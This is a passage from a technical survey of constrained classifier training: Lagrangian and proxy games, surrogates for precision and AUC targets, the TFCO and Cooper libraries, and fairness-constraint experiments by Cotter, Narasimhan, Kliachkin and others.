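The 2018 draft also tests a simpler version that keeps the ordinary multiplier update of the zero-sum game. The multiplier updates use the true violations, and the model takes gradient steps on $g_0(\theta)+\lambda_1\tilde g_1(\theta)+\dots+\lambda_m\tilde g_m(\theta)$. This is the method in the example with five scores. It aims for low external regret and needs no matrix. The draft's description swaps the two players' roles, evidently by mistake, since the model would then have no gradient to follow. Cotter and colleagues say they have no theoretical justification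 for this version, but that it makes intuitive sense and works well in practice. An older Google guide to TFCO warned that the ordinary Lagrangian approach isn't guaranteed to work with proxies, even on a convex problem.

Some guarantee does follow from the update itself. Each round adds at least $\eta_\lambda g_i$ to the multiplier. If the multiplier starts at zero, the average violation over $T$ rounds is therefore at most

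$$\frac{\lambda_i^{(T)}}{\eta_\lambda T}.$$

In the five-score example, the multiplier is 1.8 after 100 rounds, so the average violation is at most 1.8 percentage points. This bound holds for any model, including a neural network, if the updates use counts over the whole training set. It applies to a mixture that draws every round's model equally often, but not to the last model alone.

The bound goes to zero if the multiplier stays bounded. An ideal optimiser keeps it bounded when the proxies are upper bounds and some model satisfies them with a margin $\gamma$. Once the multipliers add up to much more than $B/\gamma$, the model step produces violations that push them back down. The average loss is then at most $\rho+\eta_\lambda m/2$ above that of the best model that satisfies the proxies, if no violation exceeds 1 in size. With an exact optimiser, four limits, $B=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta_\lambda=0.01$,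 about 100,000 rounds are enough to limit the average violation to one percentage point and the extra loss to 0.02. A guarantee of this kind therefore doesn't require swap regret.

### A guarantee for the sigmoid

The guarantees on the loss so far compare the result only with models that satisfy the proxies. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) look for a guarantee that refers to the true limits. They also use ordinary multipliers and true counts, with a sigmoid $\sigma(az)$ of steepness $a$ in the model's step. They note that this multiplier update is simpler than one based on swap regret.

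Let $\mathcal L$ be the Lagrangian with true counts, and let $\theta_\sigma$ minimise the version with sigmoids for given multipliers. Chamon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal L(\theta_\sigma,\lambda)\ \le\ \min_\theta\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)+2\,\big(1-\sigma(a\tau)\big)\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i .$$

The proof requires every score to be at least $\tau$ from the threshold, both for $\theta_\sigma$ and for the model that minimises the true Lagrangian. At that distance, the sigmoid differs from the indicator by at most $1-\sigma(a\tau)$, and this error enters once for each model. The sigmoid doesn't have to be an upper bound on the indicator, so the result can cover parity limits in both directions.

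The assumption about the scores is strong, because it has to hold for all multipliers. If the model changes gradually as the multipliers change, the score of any case whose prediction changes must pass through the threshold. The bound can also be loose. In the paper's experiment, the scores were probabilities with a threshold of one half, and $a$ was 8. If every probability is at least 0.1 from the threshold, the extra term is 0.62 times the sum of the multipliers. Even at the largest possible distance of 0.5, it is 0.036 times that sum.

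The experiment used the COMPAS data on reoffending. Chamon and colleagues required the predicted reoffending rate in each of four racial groups to be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate. They trained a logistic classifier for 1,000 passes over the data and updated the multipliers once per pass. Without the constraint, the classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of Black defendants and 38.4% of all defendants in the test data. With the constraint, the rate for Black defendants was 1.5 points above the overall rate, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. The predicted rate for white defendants rose from 24.1% to 39.8%.

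The classifier used race as a feature. Being Black raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% before the constraint was added and lowered them by 40% afterwards. In a logistic model, changing a group's coefficient is equivalent to moving that group's threshold, so part of the constraint's effect was the same as setting a separate threshold for each group.

### Software

TFCO, a library Google announced in 2020, supports both kinds of update. Google Research's documentation, *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)*, says that the user writes the objective and the limits as expressions such as "recall is at least 0.9", and the library constructs the proxies. By default, the library trains the model on the hinge and updates the multipliers using the true count. The documentation recommends the proxy-Lagrangian optimiser for problems with proxies, but says the ordinary one may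 also work well.

In the documentation's example, a linear model must achieve 90% recall on 1,000 simulated cases, 200 of them mislabeled. Recall is 80.2% without the constraint and 89.98% with it, one true positive short of the requirement. The average hinge loss rises from 0.613 to 0.684. The example keeps only the last model, whereas the theorem covers a mixture of models.

Google Research also warns against drawing a very small group's examples from ordinary training batches. Few batches contain enough of its members, so the gradients are noisy and training is slow. It's usually better to give each rare group its own data set and draw batches from that.

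Google Research last changed the TFCO code on 9 July 2021, and the project had published no formal releases by June 2026. The library was written for TensorFlow 1.14 and later, so a team that uses it with a recent version of TensorFlow may have to fix incompatibilities itself.

Cooper, the PyTorch library by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, is the more practical choice for new work. In 2025 they described it as actively maintained, and it supported PyTorch 1.13 to 2.3. It had two releases by April 2026. It can train the model on proxies while updating the multipliers using the true constraints. Its multiplier updates are mostly variants of gradient ascent, and the 2025 paper does not list a swap-regret update. It also includes the augmented Lagrangian and a controller that damps oscillations in the multipliers, and it works with PyTorch's standard optimisers.

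## Targets for AUC and for precision at a fixed recall

The games in the last two sections enforce limits on weighted sums of rates, all measured at one threshold. Two common targets, precision and AUC, do not have this form, because precision is a ratio of two counts and AUC (the area under the ROC curve) covers every threshold.

### A minimum precision

Let TP and FP be the numbers of true and false positives. Multiplying out the fraction turns a minimum precision of $\alpha$ into a condition without a ratio:

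$$\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}}\ge\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(1-\alpha)\,\text{TP}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\text{FP}.$$

With $\alpha=90\%$, there must be at least nine true positives for every false positive. Each count is a positive rate times the size of a set, so the right-hand form is an ordinary rate constraint.

Cotter and colleagues warn that a small violation of this condition does not necessarily mean an equally small loss of precision. If the true positives fall short of $\alpha(\text{TP}+\text{FP})$ by a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases, the precision is $\alpha-\varepsilon/p^+(D)$. Every row of the table has a shortfall of ten cases in a set of 10,000, a violation of 0.1 percentage points.

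| Positive predictions | True positives needed for 90% | True positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 89.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 80% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 40% |

Adding a second constraint that sets a minimum positive rate limits this effect. If the classifier must predict positive for at least 1% of cases, a violation of 0.1 points leaves precision at most ten points below its target. The minimum also rules out a classifier that never predicts positive, which satisfies the multiplied-out condition because both sides are zero.

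Precision on new samples poses another difficulty because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a filter flags 10 cases one day, 5 of them correctly, and 1,000 the next day, 904 of them correctly. Its precision over both days is 90%, but the average of the two daily precisions is about 70%.

Precision at a fixed recall is easier to handle. If a classifier must catch 95% of 1,000 positives, it has 950 true positives, and its precision is highest when it has the fewest false positives. The problem is then Neyman-Pearson classification with the classes swapped. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) gives an example of why adjusting the threshold alone may not be enough. The most accurate linear classifier in the example is right on 90% of cases, but lowering its threshold to reach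 95% recall reduces its precision to 50%. A different linear classifier has about 65% precision at the same recall. With 1,000 positives, that means about 510 false positives instead of 950.

### Hinge bounds on the two counts

Eban and colleagues replace both counts with hinge sums. If $z$ is a case's score minus the threshold $b$, and there are $n^+$ positive cases, then

$$L^+=\sum_{\text{positives}}\max(0,1-z),\qquad L^-=\sum_{\text{negatives}}\max(0,1+z),\qquad \text{TP}\ge n^+-L^+,\qquad \text{FP}\le L^- .$$

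To maximise recall at a precision of at least $\alpha$, they minimise $L^+$ subject to $(1-\alpha)(n^+-L^+)\ge\alpha L^-$. Any model that meets this condition also has the required precision on the training data. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the problem becomes the zero-sum game

$$\min_{\theta,b}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ (1+\lambda)\,L^+ +\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,L^- -\lambda\,n^+ .$$

For a fixed multiplier, this is an SVM with weighted examples, up to a regularisation term. With $\alpha=90\%$ and $\lambda=1$, each positive has weight 2 and each negative has weight 9. As $\lambda$ rises, the weight of a positive relative to a negative falls towards one ninth. Practitioners often reweight the classes by hand, which amounts to guessing the multiplier.

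The bounds can be very strict. Suppose a model scores 40 of 100 positives at 1, the other 60 at −1, and every negative at −1 or below. It makes no false positives, so its precision is 100%. But $L^+$ is 120, which makes the lower bound on the true positives −20, so the model fails the surrogate condition for every $\alpha$ below 100%. A model that flags no examples also always fails the condition.

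### Slicing the curve into anchor points

For AUC, Eban and colleagues approximate the area by a sum over a few points on the curve, called anchor points. Cotter and colleagues write the version for the ROC curve with $L$ slices as

$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ \max_{b:\ \text{FPR}(b)\le \ell/L}\text{TPR}(b)\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates at threshold $b$, and $\kappa$ is the required AUC. They choose the best threshold in each slice from a fixed list of candidates.

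Take five positives and eight negatives, ranked from the highest score to the lowest as + + − + − − + − − + − − −. With four slices, the sum uses these points:

| False positive rate at most | Negatives allowed above the threshold | Positives caught | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 75% | 6 | 5 | 100% |
| 100% | 8 | 5 | 100% |

The average over the four slices is 85%. AUC also equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The positive scores higher in 31 of the 40 pairs, so the exact AUC is 77.5%. The four-slice figure is too high because each slice uses the true positive rate at its right-hand edge, so the model would appear to meet an 80% requirement that it fails. With 100 slices, the approximation is 77.8%.

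During training, each anchor has its own threshold $b_t$ and its own multiplier $\lambda_t$, while all the anchors share one model. With four slices and $n^-$ negatives, the zero-sum game is

$$\min_{\theta,\,b_1,\dots,b_4}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_4\ge0}\ \frac14\sum_{t=1}^{4}\left[\frac{L^+(b_t)}{n^+}+\lambda_t\left(\frac{L^-(b_t)}{n^-}-\frac t4\right)\right].$$

Eban and colleagues write out the corresponding game for the precision-recall curve, where the anchors are levels of precision. Placing anchors in only part of the range gives a partial AUC, such as the area where the false positive rate is below 5%.

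Their 2016 experiments measured the area under the precision-recall curve. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, this area rose from 84.6% with an ordinary loss to 94.2%, and results were practically the same with 5, 10 or 20 anchors. However, an existing pairwise loss, which compares positives with negatives, did equally well. The anchors helped more with recall at 95% precision, which was 36.6 percentage points higher than with the ordinary loss and 1.9 points higher than with the pairwise loss. On the larger ImageNet collection, the area rose from 82.2% to 83.3%, while accuracy fell by 0.4%. On an internal Google collection of over 300 million images, it rose from 42% to 48%. These results show that the method scales to very large data sets, but most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from training for ranking, which the pairwise loss also does.

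### Equal AUC, different decisions

A deployed classifier uses one threshold, and its performance at that threshold is hard to judge from AUC. The three invented models in the table all have an AUC of 90%. The last column is the average recall over false positive rates from 0% to 10%, which is the partial AUC rescaled to run from 0% to 100%.

| How the model ranks the positives | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% | Partial AUC up to 10% |
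|---|---|---|---|
| 80% above every negative, the rest spread evenly among the negatives | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread | 30% | 70% | 53% |
| All just below the top 10% of negatives | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A security filter that may flag at most 1% of harmless files would catch 80% of the malware with the first model and none with the third. An AUC constraint would accept both models or reject both. It also doesn't limit how many files the filter flags, because changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

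Partial AUC separates these three models, but it is still an average over thresholds. If a model ranks every positive just below the top 1.9% of negatives, its partial AUC is also 81%, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero. A team that knows its operating point is better off constraining the rates at that point.

### Thresholds that follow the model

With many anchors, the game has many thresholds and multipliers to adjust at once. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021) remove the multipliers in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*. If no two cases have the same score, moving the threshold alone can bring a rate to any achievable target. The threshold that meets the target is therefore a function of the model's parameters, $b=h(\theta)$, and training can minimise the objective without a separate constraint.

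No formula for $h$ is usually available, but the implicit function theorem gives its slope. Let $\tilde f$ be the smoothed objective and $\tilde g(\theta,b)=0$ the smoothed constraint. Where the constraint holds and its slope in $b$ is not zero,

$$\nabla h=-\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\tilde g}{\partial\tilde g/\partial b},\qquad \text{total gradient}=\nabla_\theta\tilde f+\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial b}\,\nabla h .$$

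The second term accounts for the movement of the threshold. For example, if a change in the parameters raised every score by 0.1, the threshold would also have to rise by 0.1 and no decision would change, so the total gradient in that direction is zero. Only changes that improve the separation of positives from negatives lower the objective.

The algorithm takes a gradient step on the model and adjusts the threshold by the predicted amount. Because this prediction is approximate, the algorithm also resets the threshold at regular intervals so that the true count meets the target on recent batches. The algorithm therefore uses the surrogate only to compute gradients, as in the games with a one-sided relaxation.

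Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with a separate classifier for each of several attributes. They compared it with ordinary training and with Google's TFCO library. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier for lipstick missed 44.0% of positives after ordinary training, 42.6% with TFCO and 37.5% with the new method. At 10%, the figures were 6.6%, 5.9% and 4.7%. Kumar and colleagues write that the new method did best in all 24 of these comparisons, but in their table TFCO is ahead by 0.1 points in one.

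The results for partial AUC were more mixed. On average, TFCO was slightly ahead for false positive rates up to 2%, and the new method was ahead for rates up to 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. TFCO also did very badly on some tasks. For smiling faces and rates up to 5%, its partial AUC was 65.0, compared with 83.5 for ordinary training and 84.8 for the new method. TFCO's game had ten targets in this experiment, which may have made it harder to tune.

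Another test aimed for high precision at recalls of 95% and above. Training for this goal instead of in the ordinary way raised the score from 15.1 to 23.0 on a data set with 4% positives, but left it at 47.0 on one with 30% positives. The gains are largest where the target lies far from the region that ordinary training favours.

### Functions of several rates

Some targets, such as the G-mean, combine rates in ways that choosing a single threshold cannot handle. The G-mean is the square root of the true positive rate times the true negative rate, and replacing these rates with their hinge bounds can make the formula meaningless. If half of the positives score 1 and half score −3, the bound on the true positive rate is −100%, and the square root may not exist.

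Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, separate the rates from the function that combines them. To minimise $\psi(R_1,\dots,R_K)$, where $\psi$ rises with each rate, they introduce a variable $\xi_k$ for each rate and require $R_k(\theta)\le\xi_k$. The Lagrangian is

$$\psi(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K)+\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\big(R_k(\theta)-\xi_k\big).$$

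One player chooses the model in this expression, a second chooses the variables $\xi_k$, and a third chooses the multipliers. Only the model player replaces the rates with surrogates, so $\psi$ is never evaluated at a value that a rate cannot take.

For given multipliers, the second player picks the $\xi_k$ at which the slopes of $\psi$ equal the multipliers. The multipliers therefore act as the current weights on the rates. For example, if the target is $\sqrt{\text{FPR}^2+\text{FNR}^2}$ and the model has a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30%, the slopes are 0.32 and 0.95. The model's next step then weights the false negative rate three times as heavily as the false positive rate. The weights move closer together if the two rates do.

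For convex functions of rates, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture of models comes close to the best value of the surrogate problem. They prove a similar result for such functions as constraints, which also covers the simpler scheme with ordinary multipliers and true counts that Cotter and colleagues had used without a proof. If the loss and the constraints have equal priority, both error bounds shrink with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

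This theory does not cover differences between ratios. A minimum precision for one group becomes linear after multiplying by the denominator, but a limit on the difference in precision between two groups has two denominators, and multiplying by both leaves products of counts. For such limits, Narasimhan and colleagues offer two algorithms that they describe as heuristics. One gives each numerator and each denominator its own variable.

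In experiments with a convex target, the aim was to bring each group's positive rate close to the overall share of positive labels, as measured by KL divergence, while keeping the error rate within 10% of an unconstrained model's. On data about crime in US communities, the game reduced the divergence from 0.224 to 0.094, while a version in which the multipliers also responded to surrogates reduced it only to 0.158. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced it to 0.005 but raised the error rate by 40%. On law-school records, the version with surrogates throughout did better than the game, with a divergence of 0.040 compared with 0.054.

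### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly maximise AUC and place constraints on other quantities. In *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study partial AUC, which compares the positives only with the highest-scoring negatives. Earlier methods for neural networks compared every such pair in a batch, which can mean up to 65,536 pairs for 256 positives and 256 negatives. Jiang and colleagues use a minimax formulation with one term per example, or 512 terms for the same batch, and learn the cut-off for the top negatives instead of sorting them.

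One of their two versions has no approximation error, but only relative to a partial AUC that already uses a squared loss. With that loss, a positive scored 0.3 above a negative is ranked correctly, but the pair still adds 0.49 to the loss. *FairPOT* (2025) repeats an older warning that such surrogates can differ greatly from the rankings they are meant to measure. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) covers training data with no labelled negatives.

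Fairness papers limit how much AUC can differ between groups. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires every group's AUC to stay close to the overall AUC. A model that ranks at random meets this requirement because its AUC is 50% for every group, so the method also maximises the overall AUC.

*Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) maximises a smoothed AUC while keeping two groups' true and false positive rates within half a percentage point of each other at seven thresholds. It adds each violation to the loss with a fixed weight instead of using multipliers. Under the paper's assumptions, a large enough weight brings the solution close to one that meets the limits. Squared violations need a far larger weight because they have almost no slope near zero. On the Adult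 census data, a weight of 20 was enough for plain violations, compared with 800 for squared ones. Finding the weight took a search over eight values, and the limits apply to sigmoid averages, not to counts. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025) extends this approach with a smoothed penalty.

For precision and recall at one threshold, Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, avoid approximating the counts. They first show how large the error from a sigmoid approximation can be. In their example, positives make up 20% of cases and are spread evenly between −0.5 and 2, while negatives are spread evenly between −2 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 gives 100% precision and 60% recall. When a sigmoid of steepness 2 replaces the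 indicator, the estimated precision stays below 80% at every threshold, so a 90% precision requirement looks impossible to meet. A steeper sigmoid would reduce the error but, as Yao and colleagues warn, make training harder.

Their method gives each training case a variable $s$ between 0 and 1 that stands for its prediction. For a score $f$ between 0 and 1 and a threshold $t$, they use the condition

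$$s+\max(0,\,s+f-t-1)-\max(0,\,s+f-t)=0 .$$

When $f \neq t$, this equality holds only if $s$ is 1 for scores above the threshold and 0 for scores below it. Unlike the indicator, the left-hand side has a slope that training can use. With $t=0.5$, $f=0.3$ and $s=1$ it equals 0.2, and raising the score to 0.4 lowers it to 0.1. Training can reduce the mismatch by raising the score, whereas slightly lowering $s$ would leave it at 0.2. The final algorithm relaxes the equalities to inequalities, which does not change the best solution, and penalises violations with a growing weight.

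Peng and colleagues report better results than TFCO and several reweighting methods on four data sets of images, text and card transactions. On the card transactions, a model trained with extra weight on fraud had a recall of 87% but a precision of 19% on the training data. Adjusting only the threshold to meet a 90% precision target reduced recall to 17%. Their new method needs an extra variable and an extra constraint for every training case, and they leave extending it to training on random batches for future work.

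## How well trained models met their limits in experiments

The guarantees for constrained training assume an ideal optimiser or far more rounds than anyone runs, so only experiments can show how closely trained models meet their limits. Cotter and colleagues included a broad early comparison in their 2018 draft on rate constraints and published a later version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019. The figures below come from the draft.

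### Seven data sets and thirteen models

Three of the data sets are public benchmarks and four come from Google. The Google tasks are to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business (Business Entity Resolution), which business listings are worth showing (Thresholding), whether a search query calls for a map (Map Intent) and which search results are too irrelevant to keep (Filtering).

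| Data set | Training cases | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 31,647 | Similar positive rates in five age groups, with a slack of two percentage points |
| Adult | 34,189 | Recall among women, men, Black people and white people at least 95% of overall recall |
| COMPAS | 4,320 | Recall in the same four groups at most five points above overall recall |
| Business Entity Resolution | 11,560 | 95% recall in 16 countries, for chains and for other businesses; accuracy on other businesses at most ten points below accuracy on chains |
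| Thresholding | 70,874 | 67% accuracy on 1,814 examples labelled by experts |
| Map Intent | 420,000 | Accuracy in each of ten regions at least as high as that of the model in use |
| Filtering | 1,282,532 | In each of ten regions, at most 5% of the old model's correct decisions lost |

The experiments used linear models for Bank Marketing and Adult, small neural networks for the next three data sets, and ensembles of interpolated look-up tables for the last two.

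Cotter and colleagues trained each model without constraints and with three versions of the game. In one version, both players used the hinge. In the other two, the multipliers depended on true counts, through either the proxy-Lagrangian with its swap-regret matrix or ordinary multiplier updates. They took a final classifier from each game in four ways: an equal mixture of all the saved models, the mixture after shrinking, the best single model and the last model. This gave twelve constrained variants and one unconstrained baseline. They tuned the learning rates of the model and the multipliers for each variant separately, in powers of ten around 0.001.

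The table shows the results of the shrunk mixtures on four data sets. Each cell gives the test error, followed by the largest violation of any limit on test data, in percentage points.

| Data set | No constraints | Hinge for both players | True counts, swap regret | True counts, ordinary multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 27.6% / 32.3 | 33.7% / −0.1 | 32.4% / 1.3 | 32.4% / 0.7 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 15.2% / 23.6 | 25.4% / 2.8 | 19.8% / 9.0 | 20.6% / 7.5 |
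| Map Intent | 31.0% / 3.2 | 31.2% / 3.1 | 30.0% / 1.8 | 31.0% / 2.3 |
| Adult | 14.3% / 5.6 | 14.4% / 0.3 | 14.3% / 5.6 | 14.3% / 0.6 |

### Where the constraints worked and where they failed

On Filtering, the old model was wrong on 39.7% of test cases. Training without constraints lowered the error to 27.6%, but in the worst region the new model got wrong about 37% of the cases that the old one had got right. The proxy-Lagrangian reduced that share to about 6%, and the hinge reduced it to just under the permitted 5%. The hinge mixture made about 4,800 more errors than the proxy-Lagrangian mixture on the 366,440 test cases, but both were at least six percentage points more accurate than the old model.

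Business Entity Resolution is the clearest case of the hinge over-constraining. Most of its limits are minimum recalls, and the hinge counts a confidently missed positive as more than one miss. On the training data, both mixtures met the limits exactly after shrinking, but the hinge mixture had an error rate of 24.1%, compared with 17.5% for the proxy-Lagrangian mixture. Without shrinking, the hinge mixture beat the limits by 2.6 points and had an error rate of 33%. On new data, however, the hinge mixtures had smaller violations than the other methods. Cotter and colleagues attribute the other methods' large test violations to the small samples from some of the 16 countries.

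On Map Intent, all four hinge variants broke the limits by 1.7 to 1.9 points on the training data, about as much as the unconstrained model. The proxy-Lagrangian met the limits in training and also lowered the training error from 30.9% to 29.5%. Adding constraints cannot lower the minimum possible error, so the unconstrained run must have stopped short of that minimum. The limits here were minimum accuracies, so enforcing them by true counts probably pushed the model towards fewer errors overall.

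On Adult, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture came close to the limits on the training and validation data but not on the test data. Its largest violation was 1.8 points in training, down from 8.0 without constraints, and 0.2 points in validation. On the test data, it was 5.6 points, the same as without constraints. With ordinary multipliers, the shrunk mixture met the limits exactly in training and missed them by 0.6 points in testing.

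Cotter and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the small number of Black people with a positive label. There were 345 in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data. If the true recall were 60%, recall measured on 179 people would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and on 42 people about 7.6 points. A difference of five points on one split of the data is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

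On Bank Marketing, the last model from the hinge game is degenerate, predicting that no customer will sign up for the bank's product. Its positive rate is zero in every age group, so it meets all the limits with the full two points to spare, and no other variant had a lower violation. It is wrong on 11.4% of test cases, compared with 9.4% for the unconstrained model. Meeting the limits did not require this higher error, since the best single model from the proxy-Lagrangian met them with an error of 9.3%.

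On COMPAS, the last hinge model broke the limits on the training data by 12.8 points, more than the unconstrained model's 11.5 points. Plots of the training runs show both the error and the violation swinging up and down. Cotter and colleagues suggest that the game may have no stable single solution, as in the small example with $-\theta^2$. This is plausible, but overly large step sizes could cause similar swings. Either way, the quality of the last model depends on when training stops. The best single model with ordinary multipliers met the limits on test data with 0.9 points to spare, and its error of 31.0% was no higher than the unconstrained model's.

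The Thresholding experiment combined a large set of unreliable labels with the small expert set. Training on the unreliable labels alone gave 36% error on the expert examples, above the 33% limit. Training only on the expert examples raised the error on the large test set from 35.4% to 39.3%. With the constraint, most variants met the expert limit and had test errors between 35.2% and 36%. But the draft measures expert error only on the examples used in training. A model trained only on those examples had 28% error on them, compared with 33% in earlier cross-validation, so the error on new expert examples could be several points higher than measured.

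### How often the limits held on test data

On the other six data sets, which have separate test results, the hinge variants met every limit on test data in 12 of 24 cases, and the variants with true counts did so in 9 of 48. Many of the misses were small, but they show that a model trained to meet a limit exactly can miss it on test data. Of the twelve shrunk mixtures trained with true counts, nine met all their limits on the training data, but only one did on the test data.

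The shrinking step causes much of this drop. Its linear program minimizes error within the limits, which usually puts the mixture exactly on a limit. As with the Neyman-Pearson thresholds, a rate that is exactly at the limit on one sample is about as likely to be above it as below it on the next. With ten limits, the chance that all of them hold is even smaller. The hinge variants often met the limits with a margin after training, so more of them also met the limits on new data, but they made more errors.

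### What Cotter and colleagues concluded

Cotter and colleagues conclude that rate constraints are useful in practice. On six of the seven data sets, all but Adult, their preferred variants reduced constraint violations on the test data while keeping error reasonable. Map Intent had 148,800 extra conditions requiring the score to rise or fall steadily with certain features, and these caused no problems.

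They are more cautious about their own method. They had expected the hinge to over-constrain more than it did. The evidence for true counts was stronger on the training data. They write that the shrunk mixture with ordinary multipliers had lower error and lower violation there than the hinge mixture on all seven data sets, but their tables show lower error on six and equal violation on most. On the test data, most comparisons were trade-offs between error and violation, so they call it inconclusive whether the proxy-Lagrangian gives better solutions in practice.

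The experiments also showed no clear need for swap regret and no evidence that its more complicated update was worthwhile. Ordinary multipliers usually gave slightly lower test violations and slightly higher test errors than the swap-regret version, which was better on both measures only on Map Intent.

The theory requires a randomised classifier, but the best single model often did as well as the shrunk mixture. However, Cotter and colleagues advise against keeping the last model, which was worse than the best one on both test measures for four of the seven data sets.

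The draft's tables give one number for each variant and no measure of variation between runs. The comparison also lacks a baseline that sets separate thresholds for groups after ordinary training, which was possible on Bank Marketing, Adult and COMPAS because the classifiers had access to each person's group. This omission matters because Cruz and Hardt later found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched the best constrained training for equalised odds.

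### The 2025 census benchmark

More recent experiments have focused on algorithms that handle smooth constraints during stochastic training. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on US census data, using a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and its inputs do not include the person's group.

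Two of the algorithms use the augmented Lagrangian, which includes a penalty on the squared constraint violation. One is the plain version, and the other, SSL-ALM, also pulls the parameters towards a slowly moving average of their earlier values to damp oscillation. The switching subgradient method has no multipliers. It estimates the violation on a small batch, then takes a step to reduce the violation if it is above a tolerance, or to reduce the loss if it is not. Stochastic Ghost uses batches of random size and chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem in which linear approximations replace the constraints.

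None of these algorithms has a convergence guarantee for the problem. The theory of SSL-ALM, for example, covers only linear constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm with a guarantee for networks whose loss and constraints are non-convex and non-smooth.

The benchmark limits differences in average loss between groups rather than differences in rates, because the loss changes continuously with the parameters. In the first experiment, on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, the average losses of white and non-white people could differ by at most 0.005. In the second, on people in Virginia, the average loss of each of five marital-status groups had to be within 0.05 of the mean across groups. The baselines were ordinary training and training with a fixed penalty.

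The table gives results on validation data at the settings the researchers chose, averaged over the last 20 saved models of five runs. The violation appears to be the amount over the limit.

| Method | Loss, Oklahoma | Violation, Oklahoma | Loss, Virginia | Largest violation, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.406 | 0.020 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.539 | 0.004 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
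| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 | – | – |
| SSL-ALM | 0.447 | 0.007 | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 0.587 | 0.007 |

On the Oklahoma data, the two augmented Lagrangian methods reduced the violation by about two thirds with a modest increase in loss. They met the limit on the training data, but none of the twelve settings tried for them met it on average on the validation data. The fixed penalty and the switching method came closer to the limit, but with a much higher loss. An untrained network has a loss of about 0.7, so the switching method, at 0.567, achieved less than half the reduction in loss that ordinary training does. Kliachkin and colleagues could not find settings that let the switching method both learn well and stay within the limit.

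Stochastic Ghost was the noisiest method and the hardest to tune. Its poor results may partly reflect a mistake in the settings. The selected value of one parameter is 0.1 in the paper's appendix but 0.8 in the main text. With 0.8 and the other settings unchanged, the validation violation was 0.085 instead of 0.015.

In Virginia, the tuned penalty had the lowest loss of the methods that nearly met the limits, but its results depended heavily on its weight. The largest violation was 0.030 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.001 at 0.4, and the loss was noticeably higher at 0.5. All four tested settings of SSL-ALM had practically no violation and losses between 0.530 and 0.542. These results support the argument of Ramirez and colleagues that constraints are easier to tune than penalties, but they do not support the claim that constraints produce a better model. On test data, the penalised model eventually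 broke the limit for divorced people, while the three constrained methods stayed within the limits.

Limits on losses also affected rates unevenly. In the Oklahoma test data, the two groups' positive rates differed by about 20 percentage points after ordinary training, by the paper's formula. The plain augmented Lagrangian reduced the gap to about 12 points but raised the error rate from 20.9% to 24.4%. SSL-ALM reduced the gap to about 17 points, with an error rate of 22.3%. The switching method left a gap of about 21 points even though the researchers judged that it satisfied its constraint best, so an engineer who needs similar approval rates cannot rely on similar losses.

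### The toolkit and newer comparisons

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) then released several of these algorithms in *humancompatible.train*, a Python package for PyTorch. A training loop calls one function to update the model, as usual, and another to update the multipliers. The package can also draw the same number of cases from every group for each batch, so that each batch has the cases needed to estimate a constraint.

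The paper's demonstration uses data for 46,144 people in Virginia and requires the positive rate in each of five marital-status groups to be within five percentage points of the overall rate. SSL-ALM and the switching method both stayed within these bounds in five one-minute runs, and SSL-ALM lowered the loss faster. The paper plots only the loss and constraint values, so it is unclear how much the limits reduced accuracy. It computes the rates with Fairret, a library of differentiable fairness terms, so the limits probably apply to average predicted probabilities, not to counted decisions.

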